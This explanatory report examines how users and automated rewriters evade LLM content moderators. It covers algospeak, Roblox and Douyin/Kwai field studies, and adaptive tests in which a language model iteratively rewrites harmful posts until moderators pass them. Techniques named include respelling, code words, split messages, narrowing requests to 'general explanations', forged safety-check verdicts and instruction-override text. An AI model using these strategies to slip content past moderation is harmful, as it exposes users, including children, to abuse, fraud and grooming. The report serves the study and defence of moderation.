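# Evasion of LLM content moderators, and whether questioning the author makes detection more robust

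## What an LLM moderator decides, and how questioning differs from reading

Content moderation means deciding whether a user's post breaks the rules of a website or app, and acting on that decision. Large platforms long divided this work between human reviewers and software trained to recognise particular violations. Meta and other companies now give a growing part of it to large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. An LLM moderator receives a post and a policy and decides whether the post breaks the policy.

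In March 2026 Meta said it would cut back on outside contractors and rely more on AI, including tools built on LLMs (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). The Financial Times has since reported that LLMs had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations.

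Some users evade an LLM moderator by wording a violation so that readers understand it but the moderator misses it. One proposed remedy is to question the author and judge the answers along with the post. Whether this helps depends first on how much the moderator can learn from the post alone.

### From post to decision

In an invented example, a member of a cooking forum writes that her old kettle broke in March, and that the new one is quiet, pours well, and cost less than she expected. She names the brand and offers to answer questions. The forum prohibits promoting a product for pay without saying so.

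The forum's operator writes that rule down as the policy. The model receives the post and returns a label, usually with a score for how likely a violation is. A threshold then turns the score into an action. An operator can set two thresholds, so that the platform removes posts that score above the higher one, releases posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a similar division, in which one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system deletes the post, demotes it or passes it to a review team.

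The threshold for releasing a post matters a great deal for evasion, though it gets less attention than the threshold for removing one. In 2025 Meta was using LLMs to keep posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" they broke no rule, so that reviewers could spend their time on likelier violations, as the American public radio station WYSU (2025) reported. To evade such a system, a post only has to score low enough to stay out of the queue, even if a careful human would see a problem with it. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff still write the policies and make the final decision when a user appeals against the disabling of an account.

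A single-pass detector decides from the submitted content alone, without any exchange with the author. One type, the prompted LLM judge, is a general model with the policy in its prompt, so changing a rule means editing text. The other, the purpose-built classifier, is a model trained only to label content. Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts text into safe and unsafe, is a well-known example, and many older classifiers are far smaller. A classifier learns what counts as a violation largely from labelled examples, and what it learns can be crude. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) report in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* that ToxicBERT, a small classifier, flags a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes as toxic and threatening. When they tried a handful of statements on GPT-3.5, a general model that is now several generations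 old, added context affected its verdicts, while four small classifiers relied heavily on individual words.

The choice between the two hardly matters for the kettle post, because both receive the same few friendly sentences and neither receives financial records that could show whether the writer was paid.

### Counting the mistakes

Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the detector will flag some harmless posts and miss some violating ones. Comparing detectors requires counting both kinds of error. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rule.

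| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The studies of moderation and evasion use six measures, and all of them follow from these counts:

- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of violating posts that the detector flags: 70/100, or 0.70.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 45/900, or 0.05.
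- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations: 70/115, or 0.61.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.65.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which violating content passes the moderator. If each violating post counts as one attempt, it is 30/100, or 0.30.
- Discriminability, written d′, measures how well the detector separates violating from harmless posts, apart from how readily it flags. It equals z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Here that gives 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. A detector that cannot tell the two groups apart has a d′ of zero.

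d′ is useful because an operator can raise recall simply by lowering the threshold. If the operator lowers it until the detector flags 15 per cent of harmless posts, recall climbs from 70 to about 87 per cent at the same d′, although the detector is no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. This calculation assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real scores. Meta's claim of fewer mistakes and more violations found would point to a real gain in separation if "mistakes" means wrongful removals. The company gave percentages without counts, so they can't be converted into recall or d′.

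Precision and F1 have a different weakness: they depend on how common violations are. In the table, one post in ten breaks the rule. Violations are much rarer on real platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 per cent. If the same detector checks 100,000 posts, of which 150 are violations, it flags 105 of the violations and almost 5,000 harmless posts. Recall, false-positive rate and d′ stay the same, but precision drops from 61 per cent to about 2 per cent, and F1 from 0.65 to 0.04. Both scores rise on test sets rich in violations. When half the posts are violations, a detector that flags every post gets an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 in the sixties is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of violations.

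Meta reports "enforcement precision" as the share of all content produced that it removed wrongly. It puts that share below 0.1 per cent, with hundreds of billions of pieces produced each quarter. This measure is closer to a false-positive rate than to precision as defined above, and it does not show what share of removals were mistaken. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion pieces.

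Attack success rate varies most from study to study, because researchers define an attempt differently. Some count every violating post, while others count only posts that the moderator caught before the author reworded them. Some give the evader several tries and count the attack as successful if any try succeeds. If each try has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of five tries will succeed 83 per cent of the time against the same detector. Adaptive evasion, in which the evader revises the post after each refusal, could have a higher success rate.

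### Disguised meaning and concealed intent

There are two kinds of evasion. In the first, the harmful meaning is in the text, but in a form the moderator does not recognise, such as a code word, an emoji with a local meaning or heavy irony. The intended readers can decode it, as can a human reviewer who knows the community, and a better model could too. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the known difficulties for LLMs. Meta says its newer systems understand fast-changing code words and slang. If so, this kind of evasion should get harder as models improve, though users can invent new codes.

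In the other, called concealed intent, the text is harmless on its face but the author has a harmful purpose that it does not state. The kettle post has no hidden second meaning, and it would be allowed if a pleased customer wrote it, but it breaks the forum's rule if the manufacturer paid for it. Readers miss the concealed intent along with the moderator, since they are the people the author hopes to steer. This also makes concealed intent awkward to study, because human labellers, even experts, cannot determine the right answer from the post. A researcher has to learn the author's purpose from some other source.

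Moderation rules often depend on the author's purpose. Wang and colleagues collected examples from the large platforms. Twitter's (now X's) rules described hateful entities as those that "systematically and intentionally" promote hateful conduct, and Instagram said that it may allow hate speech that a user shares to challenge it, provided that the user makes this intent clear. The data used for automated moderation often doesn't account for intent. Of 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive posts, Wang and colleagues found that 20 mentioned intent in their instructions to labellers, and 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Only three did both and also asked who the target was. A classifier trained on such labels learns, at best, to reproduce the labellers' guesses about what the author meant.

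Wang and colleagues surveyed work up to early 2024 and concluded that the best methods at the time could not reliably infer intent from short text. Models have improved a lot since then, but part of the problem will remain however well they read, because some posts do not contain the information needed to determine intent. Suppose that a satisfied customer and a paid promoter could each have written the kettle post word for word. A single-pass detector receives the same input in both cases, so it will flag both equally often. Over many such pairs, its recall equals its false-positive rate, and d′ is zero at every threshold.

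Promoters tend to repeat themselves, mention the brand too often or sound like an advertisement, and a good reader can notice this. The text of a real post will therefore sometimes show whether its author is a promoter and sometimes be too ambiguous to tell, and how often each happens has to be measured.

Platforms can also avoid the difficulty of establishing intent by writing rules about effects. TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that "intends to or does" attack people, so a moderator can act on the attack without establishing the intent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some frameworks put observable harm first, and do not argue that intent is always the better test. Where a rule depends only on what a post does, learning the author's purpose adds little. A rule against undisclosed paid promotion is hard to rewrite this way, because an honest recommendation and a paid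 one can have the same effect on sales.

### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

If one reading of a post is not enough, a moderator can use more turns. Writers on moderation use "multi-turn" for at least three procedures, and results for one are very weak evidence about the others.

One approach is to ask the moderator model several times about the same post. An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so engineers sample many answers and take the majority, or have the model criticise its first answer and try again, which can remove random errors. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, tried both on posts and comments by AI agents, some of which had hidden instructions to promote a product or push an agenda. A single answer from the moderator, a small model named Qwen3-8B, gave an F1 of 0.635 for telling malicious from benign agents, and the majority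 of eleven answers gave 0.634. Self-criticism lowered F1 to 0.577 and raised the false-positive rate on comments from 8 to 29 per cent, though a larger model might criticise itself more sensibly. Voting among eleven answers about the kettle post still cannot reveal a payment that the post does not mention.

A detector can also read more of what the author has already written. A conversation-level detector reads several turns of an existing conversation but asks no questions. In the kettle thread, it might find that another member suggested a cheaper brand and that the author twice steered the conversation back to hers. A detector can also read the account's history, where the same kettle may turn up in six unrelated threads. This extra evidence will sometimes be decisive. Al-Lawati and colleagues used whole histories when they catalogued behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents,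 because posts that look harmless one by one can serve a common plan. But the detector can use only what already exists, so for a new account with one post and no replies, it has no more evidence than a single-pass detector.

The third procedure is to question the author. A questioning detector puts one or more questions, or probes, to the person or program behind the post and uses the answers as evidence. It might ask the kettle's owner why she chose that model, or whether she gains anything if other members buy it. Only this procedure obtains evidence that did not exist before the moderator acted. The customer and the promoter who would have written identical posts must now answer from different material, she from her experience at home with a broken kettle and he from a brief.

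Wang and colleagues propose a mild version of questioning, in which the platform asks users their purpose as they post. They think the replies could be reliable evidence of intent, and that the pause may lead users to think again. This seems plausible for people with nothing to hide, but a promoter can say he is sharing a tip and post anyway. The replies are useful only if honest and dishonest authors tend to answer differently, and a bare question about purpose invites the same answer from both.

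Questioning is also less suited to disguised meaning. A moderator could ask the author what a code word means, but a reviewer who knows the slang can interpret it without relying on the author, who has a reason to lie. The case for questioning is stronger when a post has already passed a competent reading. Bot-Mod, the questioning detector that Al-Lawati and colleagues built, questions an author only after the post has cleared a content filter.

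If the moderator questions authors whose posts pass the filter, most of them will be innocent members asked to explain ordinary posts. An AI agent can answer within seconds, but a person may be asleep, annoyed, or gone from the site for good. The operator has to decide in advance whether the post stays up in the meantime and whether silence counts against its author.

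## What observation of platforms shows about evasion

Whether questioning authors is worthwhile depends partly on how users evade moderation in practice. The most detailed field evidence comes from chat on the gaming platform Roblox and from videos recommended to teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video platforms. The researchers worked from outside the companies and could not tell whether an LLM had made the moderation decisions. Their findings concern automated moderation in general, and many of the tricks they found are much older than LLMs.

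### Algospeak and its ordinary uses

Users of early bulletin boards replaced letters with numbers, partly as a game. Chinese internet users swap politically sensitive terms for words that sound almost the same. The term "algospeak", meaning wording changed to get past automated moderation, dates from about 2021 and spread after a 2022 Washington Post article. Some early uses were harmful. Anti-vaccination groups on Facebook, for instance, renamed themselves as if they were planning parties. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

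Many people who try to evade moderation break no rules. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed creators who used algospeak for harmless subjects that TikTok seemed not to want. The creators hoped to avoid unjust penalties, including shadowbanning, in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. One creator told the trade site Journalism.co.uk, in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, that the platform had flagged her posts on basic health topics, so she began respelling words for sex and censoring words for body parts. The digital-rights group EFF points out that following a creator on TikTok does not guarantee seeing the creator's new videos. Creators therefore depend heavily on the recommendation algorithm to reach an audience, so they have a reason to avoid any word that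 might count against them.

Creators can be wrong about which words trigger moderation. A TikTok spokeswoman has called their fears misplaced, noting that many popular videos discuss subjects related to sex. But TikTok has in the past limited the visibility of LGBTQ, disabled and obese users who had broken no rule, so the suspicion has some basis. Klug and his co-authors also found that algospeak often got in the way of making good videos. Klug told Journalism.co.uk that once a platform starts detecting a spelling, users move on to a new one. Health educators therefore have to keep up with the changes, as drug dealers do.

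The health educator isn't evading moderation, because her post doesn't break any rules. But her wording can look identical to that of someone who is evading it.

### Roblox: trying again after the filter

Roblox has about 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its chat filter replaces text it flags as unacceptable with hash marks before the message appears. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded 336 hours of video of the chat window in four popular games in 2024 and 2025, on public servers with settings for players aged 9 and over and 13 and over. Text-recognition software extracted 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, and recovered about 92 per cent of messages when checked against hand-made transcripts. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, or 4 per cent.

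Kaushik and colleagues studied evasion among users with at least seven masked messages. They grouped these users by game and by the share of their messages that the filter had masked, so that neither a single game nor a few very active players would dominate. They read the chat histories of users from each group and noted how the wording changed after the filter masked a message. They stopped when they had found no new technique in three consecutive rounds of review, after covering 12,612 messages from 94 users.

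The researchers sorted the evasion techniques they observed into six categories. Users split a message over several lines, restated it in a different form, altered its spelling, used abbreviations or code words, or replaced letters with look-alike symbols. Some also tried one variant after another to see what the filter would let through. Splitting messages was the most frequent technique in the material they reviewed, but the researchers give no counts for the six categories.

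When a user sees a message masked and immediately sends it again in altered form, the filter is the most likely reason for the change. One user complained about the masking between attempts. Odd spellings and split sentences alone would be weaker evidence of evasion, because many Roblox players are still learning to write and people often split sentences across lines in chat without trying to hide anything. The hash marks aid this adaptive evasion by showing the user which version failed.

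A less visible filter may provoke less evasion. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In one, filtering offensive posts out of the newsfeed cut views of them by 95 per cent. Neither trial found a change in how users behaved. The trials did not study evasion, so the contrast with Roblox is only suggestive.

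On Roblox, a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages, though Kaushik and colleagues do not give the group's exact share. They conclude that a few users produce most of the harmful content, and recommend that Roblox use slower, better models, perhaps with human help, on users the filter has repeatedly caught. This seems a sensible use of limited computing power. But masked messages are failed attempts, so a user who evades the filter well would hardly appear in the count. The study also cannot show what proportion of all users evade moderation, because the researchers chose the 94 users for having many masked messages.

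The evidence is better on how much harmful chat gets through. Two annotators read a random sample of 2,000 blocks of 50 lines each, as they appeared after masking. They judged 287 of the 1,967 blocks in English unsafe, or about 15 per cent. Some contained disguised wording, while in others the filter had missed a plain insult or a request for personal details. The annotators did not separate the two, so the 15 per cent covers all missed violations, and the share due to evasion is unknown.

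### Douyin and Kwai: coded terms and misleading captions

For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set up accounts that imitated teenagers and collected the videos that Douyin and Kwai recommended to them. They collected 168,165 videos from ordinary feeds in July, October and December 2025, and their classifier labelled 6.11 per cent of these as potentially harmful to teenagers. Their figures on evasion come from a smaller set of 1,755 harmful videos that they annotated by hand. The harms included sexualised images of minors, self-injury, dangerous stunts and the promotion of smoking.

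The annotators found 13 types of coded language in the titles, captions, on-screen text and speech of these videos. At least 11.05 per cent of the set, or about 194 videos, contained one or more of them. Three of the types referred to self-injury, three to dangerous stunts and three to tobacco or other addictive products. The researchers defined coded language broadly and counted the ordinary name of an addictive nut as one of the types.

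A larger share, 23.36 per cent, used what the researchers call noise injection. Their creators added wholesome slogans, many emojis or labels suggesting that the video was educational, or used visual effects to cover a face or a cigarette. A video can also use coded language, so adding the two percentages would count some videos twice.

The 11.05 per cent is a lower bound because annotators could count only the codes they recognised. It is a share of harmful videos, so the share of all videos on the platforms would be far smaller. It also may not match the share among harmful videos that teenagers see, because Zhou and colleagues built the annotated set by taking recurring keywords from harmful videos and using them to find more, which could favour videos with recurring code words. The resulting mix of harmful videos differs a lot from that in ordinary feeds. Videos recruiting minors for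 exploitative or illegal work make up 18.3 per cent of the annotated set but only 2.8 per cent of the harmful videos in those feeds.

Whether these disguises kept videos online is less clear than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They write that the platforms often removed undisguised videos within a month and that disguised ones were significantly more likely to survive, but they give no separate figures for the two groups. A large difference is unlikely on Kwai, where 95.9 per cent of the harmful videos they found in December 2025 were still available a month later. If those videos used disguise as often as the annotated ones, at least 65 per cent had none. Kwai would then have lost only about 6 per cent of the undisguised videos, even if every video that disappeared was undisguised. Disguise could have made more difference on Douyin, where 83.3 per cent survived the month.

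Lax enforcement could explain why many of these videos stayed up. After a national crackdown in September 2025, the share of harmful videos in the feeds of two test accounts fell from 14.6 and 12.9 per cent in July to about 3 per cent in October. Evidently the platforms, or creators worried about penalties, could reduce the problem quickly under government pressure. The researchers also based their definition of harm on China's regulations for protecting minors online, so some videos may have stayed up because the platforms saw them and considered them acceptable.

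### What outsiders cannot observe

Any count of evasion made from outside a platform will be too low, because it omits disguises that fool both the moderator and the researchers. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some children's slang, and they could not record private servers. They searched their full collection with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025 that had found only 71 per cent of the unsafe blocks in their hand-labelled sample.

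The researchers in both studies also had to infer motives, because they did not ask users what they meant by particular posts. On Roblox, the sequence of attempts supports the inference, but a Douyin video usually comes without any earlier drafts. Its creator may have chosen a code word to avoid moderation or because everyone she knows uses it. Algospeak can become ordinary slang, and its use is then weak evidence that the speaker wants to hide something.

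The design of the moderators is also unknown. Kaushik and colleagues infer that Roblox's filter takes some account of context, because it sometimes masks whole phrases. In 2020 Roblox described using BERT, a language model far smaller than today's LLMs, but that does not establish which models handled the recorded chats. Zhou and colleagues could observe only which videos disappeared. A trick that worked in either study may therefore fail against a current LLM moderator, or it may have worked for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a limit on how much text the platform checks at once.

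### A classification by the weakness exploited

The two studies name their categories differently. Sorting the techniques by the weakness they exploit makes it easier to see what would help against each. The table has no row for trying one variant after another because that is a way to find disguises of any kind.

| Class | On Roblox | On Douyin and Kwai |
|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling or symbols | Altered spelling, look-alike symbols, some restated messages | Visual effects over a face or cigarette are a rough equivalent |
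| Coded vocabulary | Code words and abbreviations | Most of the 13 types of coded language |
| Metaphor | No separate category | Ironic or positive framing, some coded terms |
| Meaning spread over messages or media | Messages split over several lines | Harmful pictures with reassuring captions |
| Concealed intent | Ordinary-looking questions about other apps | Possibly some praise in comments |

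People can recognise a word with changed spelling from its shape or sound, but a word filter matches only exact spellings, and an LLM receives unfamiliar fragments instead of the familiar word. Kaushik and colleagues recommend approximate string matching, since it takes little computation and may catch variants that a language model misses.

Coded vocabulary can use normally spelled words that have a special meaning within a particular community. A moderator who doesn't know that meaning sees only the usual one. A list of known codes helps for a while, but *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) notes that euphemisms keep changing and that people still use the same words literally. A filter that blocks every use of a drug dealer's code word will also block posts about the weather or gardening. Human readers outside the community can also miss the coded meaning.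 The actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment under a TikTok post about sexual abuse because she had taken its code word literally, and later apologised.

A metaphor can be new each time, so no list will contain it. Readers understand it by noticing that the literal meaning makes little sense and by using what they know of the situation, such as who is speaking and what has just happened. Zhou and colleagues report irony and cheerful framing among the disguises on Douyin and Kwai, but count them in the same 11.05 per cent as fixed code words. The boundary between metaphors and code words is blurred, because a metaphor becomes a code word once enough people repeat it.

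When meaning is spread over several messages or media, a model may understand each one and still miss the whole. A player in a Roblox game sees the previous lines as well as the latest one, and someone watching a video sees a cigarette as well as the wholesome caption. The moderator lacks this context only if the platform does not supply it. Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers with and without such context on equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos. A classifier that used only text was right 79 per cent of the time, one that used only the pictures 72 per cent, and one that combined them from the start 93 per cent. A classifier that combined them in another way was right only 77 per cent of the time, so supplying both is not enough if the model relates them poorly.

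All of these disguises can make a post harder for its intended readers to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this trade-off between evasion and clarity with 700 examples of disguised COVID-19 misinformation, at five levels of disguise, and seven language models. The models detected the heavily disguised examples less often, but the altered terms also became harder to understand. The tests used language models in place of human readers, so people who share a slang might understand more than the results imply.

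Concealing intent avoids that problem because readers have nothing to decode. When Roblox players ask which other apps someone uses, it is usually small talk, but an adult who wants to move a child away from moderated chat can ask the same question. Another player can't infer the purpose from that line any better than the model can. Kaushik and colleagues could sometimes judge it from the rest of the conversation, for example when flattery or a request for a photo followed. The judgement was difficult even with 50 lines to read. When they checked 80 conversations that gpt-oss-120b had labelled as grooming, they rejected 26 of the labels.

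The comments on Douyin and Kwai are harder still to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that 43 per cent of comments on sexualised videos of minors were positive, and they consider such praise likely to be grooming. Some of it may be, but a classmate can also write that a dancer is cute, and a classifier that measures whether a comment is positive cannot determine who wrote it or why. Field studies therefore give no usable estimate of how often commenters conceal their intent. Banning all exchange of outside contact details would avoid the question of intent but also block many harmless friendships.

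### Coded wording as evidence of bad intent

The history of algospeak shows that disguise alone is not a reliable reason for a moderator to suspect a post. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies coded language in TikTok and Bluesky posts by how it encodes meaning, warns that using a code does not by itself indicate harmful intent. Vulnerable users also write in code to protect themselves.

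How strongly coded language points to harm depends on how often it appears in harmless posts. Zhou and colleagues report its frequency in harmful videos but not in harmless ones. Suppose 6.11 per cent of videos are harmful, as in their feeds, and 11.05 per cent of those use coded language. If just 2 per cent of harmless videos use it too, only about 26 per cent of the videos with coded language are harmful. That would make a coded video about four times as likely to be harmful as an average one, which is a fair reason to look at it more closely, but a moderator that removed every coded video would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

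The error would most harm people who post about sex education, abuse or mental health. Many of them adopted coded wording because they expected their posts to be removed unfairly. Punishing them for it would confirm that expectation and give them a reason to find new codes.

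## Controlled tests of moderators that judge in a single pass

Researchers studying live platforms can rarely tell which model made a decision, or why a violating post stayed up. In a controlled test, they choose the moderator, write its policy and record every verdict. In most of these tests, each moderator judges a fixed set of examples once. In an adaptive test, an evader revises the examples after seeing the verdicts, much as Roblox players reworded messages that the filter had masked. A moderator that does well on a fixed test can do badly on an adaptive one.

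### Rewriting posts until they pass

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built an adaptive test, starting with 5,002 Chinese posts that had evaded moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users had later reported. The posts contain advertising that lures people off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, or spam. Two moderation experts labelled each post independently and a third checked the result. Software then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises.

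The test searches for one rewriting strategy that works across a whole cluster of posts. In each round, a language model rewrites every post in the cluster using the current strategy, and the moderator under test judges each rewrite and gives a short reason. The same language model then compares each rewrite with the original and rates from 0 to 1 how recognisable the harmful meaning still is. It uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to propose a new strategy, which replaces the current one only if it raises the cluster's score. That score is the average of b × c over the posts, where b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 otherwise, and c is the recognisability rating.

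After twelve rounds, Jian and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success if the moderator passed it and its readability rating was at least 0.5. A rewrite that passed because nothing harmful was left in it therefore counted as a failure. For comparison, they gave the moderators the original posts, with the disguises their human authors had chosen.

| Moderator | Original posts missed (%) | Success after twelve rounds (%) |
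|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 |

Every one of these posts had already got past some platform's moderation, so the average of 38.4 per cent isn't a general miss rate. The increase to 80.3 per cent is more informative. It includes any gain from the first machine rewrite, which came before any feedback. Success then rose quickly in the early rounds before levelling off.

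Evasion rates varied widely by type of violation. Across the seven models, the evader succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time for abuse and 91.7 per cent for pornography. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are level overall, but on gambling and fraud the evader succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 71.2 per cent against Gemini. The overall score is therefore of little use to an operator whose main problem is gambling spam.

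Small models did worse. Jian and colleagues tested three open models with a few billion parameters or somewhat more, each in its original form and after extra training on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled harmful or harmless. On average, attacks succeeded against the six versions 91.2 per cent of the time. The training lowered the success rate from 92.2 to 89.1 per cent for one model, left it almost unchanged for the second, and raised it from 90.6 to 92.5 per cent for the third. It did help in some cases, such as pornographic posts against the smallest Qwen model, where the success rate fell from 98.6 to 79.0 per cent. The training data were ordinary moderation examples and included none of the rewrites that the test produced, so training on those rewrites might help more.

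### How far to trust the 80 per cent

The readability rating comes from a language model, so Jian and colleagues had people check it on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. Of the 272 that the model rated readable, people found the harmful meaning in 228, or 83.8 per cent. They also found it in 128 of the 166 that the model had rated unreadable, or 77 per cent. The rating therefore does little to separate readable rewrites from unreadable ones. (The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the researchers describe drawing only 260 rewrites from above the threshold.)

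The success rate that human readers would find could be lower than the 80.3 per cent reported by Jian and colleagues, who conclude that their figure is a conservative lower bound. If 83.8 per cent of the counted successes are real, the rate falls to about 67 per cent. The other 19.7 per cent of rewrites either failed to pass or passed with a low rating, and a human would count 77 per cent of those with a low rating as successes. Depending on how many of these passed, the human-checked rate lies between 67 and 82 per cent. The calculation is rough because the checked sample mixes leading and small models, but even its lower end is far above 38.4 per cent.

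A harder problem is that the scoring model receives the original post along with the rewrite, while a user sees only the rewrite and might miss the point. Ordinary users understood the original posts well enough to report them, but nobody has shown that they understand the rewrites that well.

The result also depends heavily on who rewrites the posts. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the evader in the main experiment partly because it refuses less often than other models. When they replaced it with Qwen3-32B, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0 to 39.9 per cent, hardly more than the 37.1 per cent of original posts that Gemini missed. With GPT-5.5 as the evader, the rate was 12.3 per cent, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or wrote something harmless in response to about four in five requests. Even twelve rounds of feedback evidently don't help much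 if the evader rewrites badly. It is not known how a practised human would compare with DeepSeek.

In other respects the test favours the evader. It gives a written reason with every verdict, while a platform user usually learns at most that a post was removed. It also tunes and scores each strategy on the same posts, so some of the measured success may not carry over to new ones. Finally, it doesn't limit failed attempts. A cluster contains about 22 posts on average, so twelve rounds mean more than 250 submissions, and a good moderator would reject most of them. Many platforms would suspend the account long before then.

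An evader could avoid suspension by practising on a different moderator, where the platform would not see the failed attempts. To test whether this works, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 finished rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them unchanged to the other two models. Between 48.7 and 55.4 per cent passed and remained readable, compared with the 32 to 37 per cent of original posts that the three models had missed. Practising on a different moderator therefore keeps perhaps half of the gain from practising on the real one.

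The study's largest omission is that Jian and colleagues gave the moderators no harmless posts. The results therefore show how often evasion succeeds at one setting of each moderator, but not how well the moderator separates harmless posts from violations. The setting was fairly lenient. The advertising policy, for example, told the moderator to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that leniency alone can't explain the increase in evasion, because the same policies applied to the original posts. But leniency could still have made the increase larger, since turning a clear violation into an ambiguous one helps an evader most when the moderator is told to pass ambiguous posts.

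### Why robustness changes with the task

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight moderators on the same altered inputs and covers false alarms properly. Five were general LLMs acting as moderators, including GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in EvoHarmBench. Two were purpose-built classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth was Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI. Its operator defines questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

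The four tasks were spotting harmful requests to a chatbot, spotting instructions hidden in material that an AI agent retrieves, choosing between the user's task and an attacker's, and spotting phishing emails. None of them uses social media posts, though phishing emails come close because they are messages meant to deceive their readers. Li and colleagues used 100 cases per condition and 50 variants of evasion. They counted an evasion as successful only if the system had flagged the same case before the change. EvoHarmBench's definition has no such restriction and includes every post.

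They also resubmitted the unaltered cases to measure how often a system's decision changed when the input had not. On harmful requests, the LLM moderators reversed 5 to 9 per cent of their decisions, and Jev reversed 1 per cent. Crude evasions, such as telling the moderator to ignore its instructions, got at most 6 per cent of blocked requests through any system. For an LLM moderator, this instability alone may explain an effect that small.

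A much more successful variant added a sentence that narrowed a harmful request to a general explanation, for teaching purposes, of why someone might do such a thing. The last column of the table shows this variant's success rate, and the columns before it show each system's performance on unaltered requests. d′ is calculated from the published recall and false-positive rates.

| System | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | d′ | Blocked requests passed after narrowing (%) |
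|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79 | 27 | 1.4 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 15 | 1.8 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 17 | 1.8 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88 | 12 | 2.3 | 25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 | 9 | 2.2 | 28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89 | 12 | 2.4 | 15 |

Jev looks the most robust in the last column and the worst in the one before it. It flagged 27 per cent of harmless requests, against 9 to 17 per cent for the LLM moderators. With 100 requests of each kind, a d′ could be off by about 0.4 in either direction, so Jev may be no worse than the two GPT models, but it is probably worse than the GLM models. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev's strictness explains both its resistance and its false alarms. If so, an operator could make any moderator somewhat more resistant by lowering its threshold, but it would then flag more innocent users. The false-positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests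 in this test were designed to resemble the harmful ones.

GPT-6 Astra's 56 per cent may overstate its weakness, too. Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the added sentence separately. On the LLM moderators, asking for a general explanation produced the whole effect by itself, and stating a teaching purpose by itself produced none. (Jev was affected only by the two together.) A message that asks why people commit a crime, and not how, may well be acceptable, so a moderator that passes it could be applying the policy correctly. Whether these passes are errors depends on what the chatbot would have written in reply, which the researchers didn't measure. This ambiguity is rarer with posts, because people read the same text that the moderator judges.

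The systems ranked differently on phishing emails than on harmful requests. Without any evasion, Jev flagged 62 of 100 phishing emails, the GPT models 61 and 64, and the GLM models 77 to 81. Li and colleagues then added text made to look like the verdict of an earlier safety check. Such forgeries had never got a blocked harmful request past Jev, but the more effective single forgeries worked on 19 and 24 per cent of the phishing emails it had flagged, and a combination worked on 29 per cent. The same combination got 33 per cent past GPT-6 Astra and 8 to 11 per cent past the GLM models.

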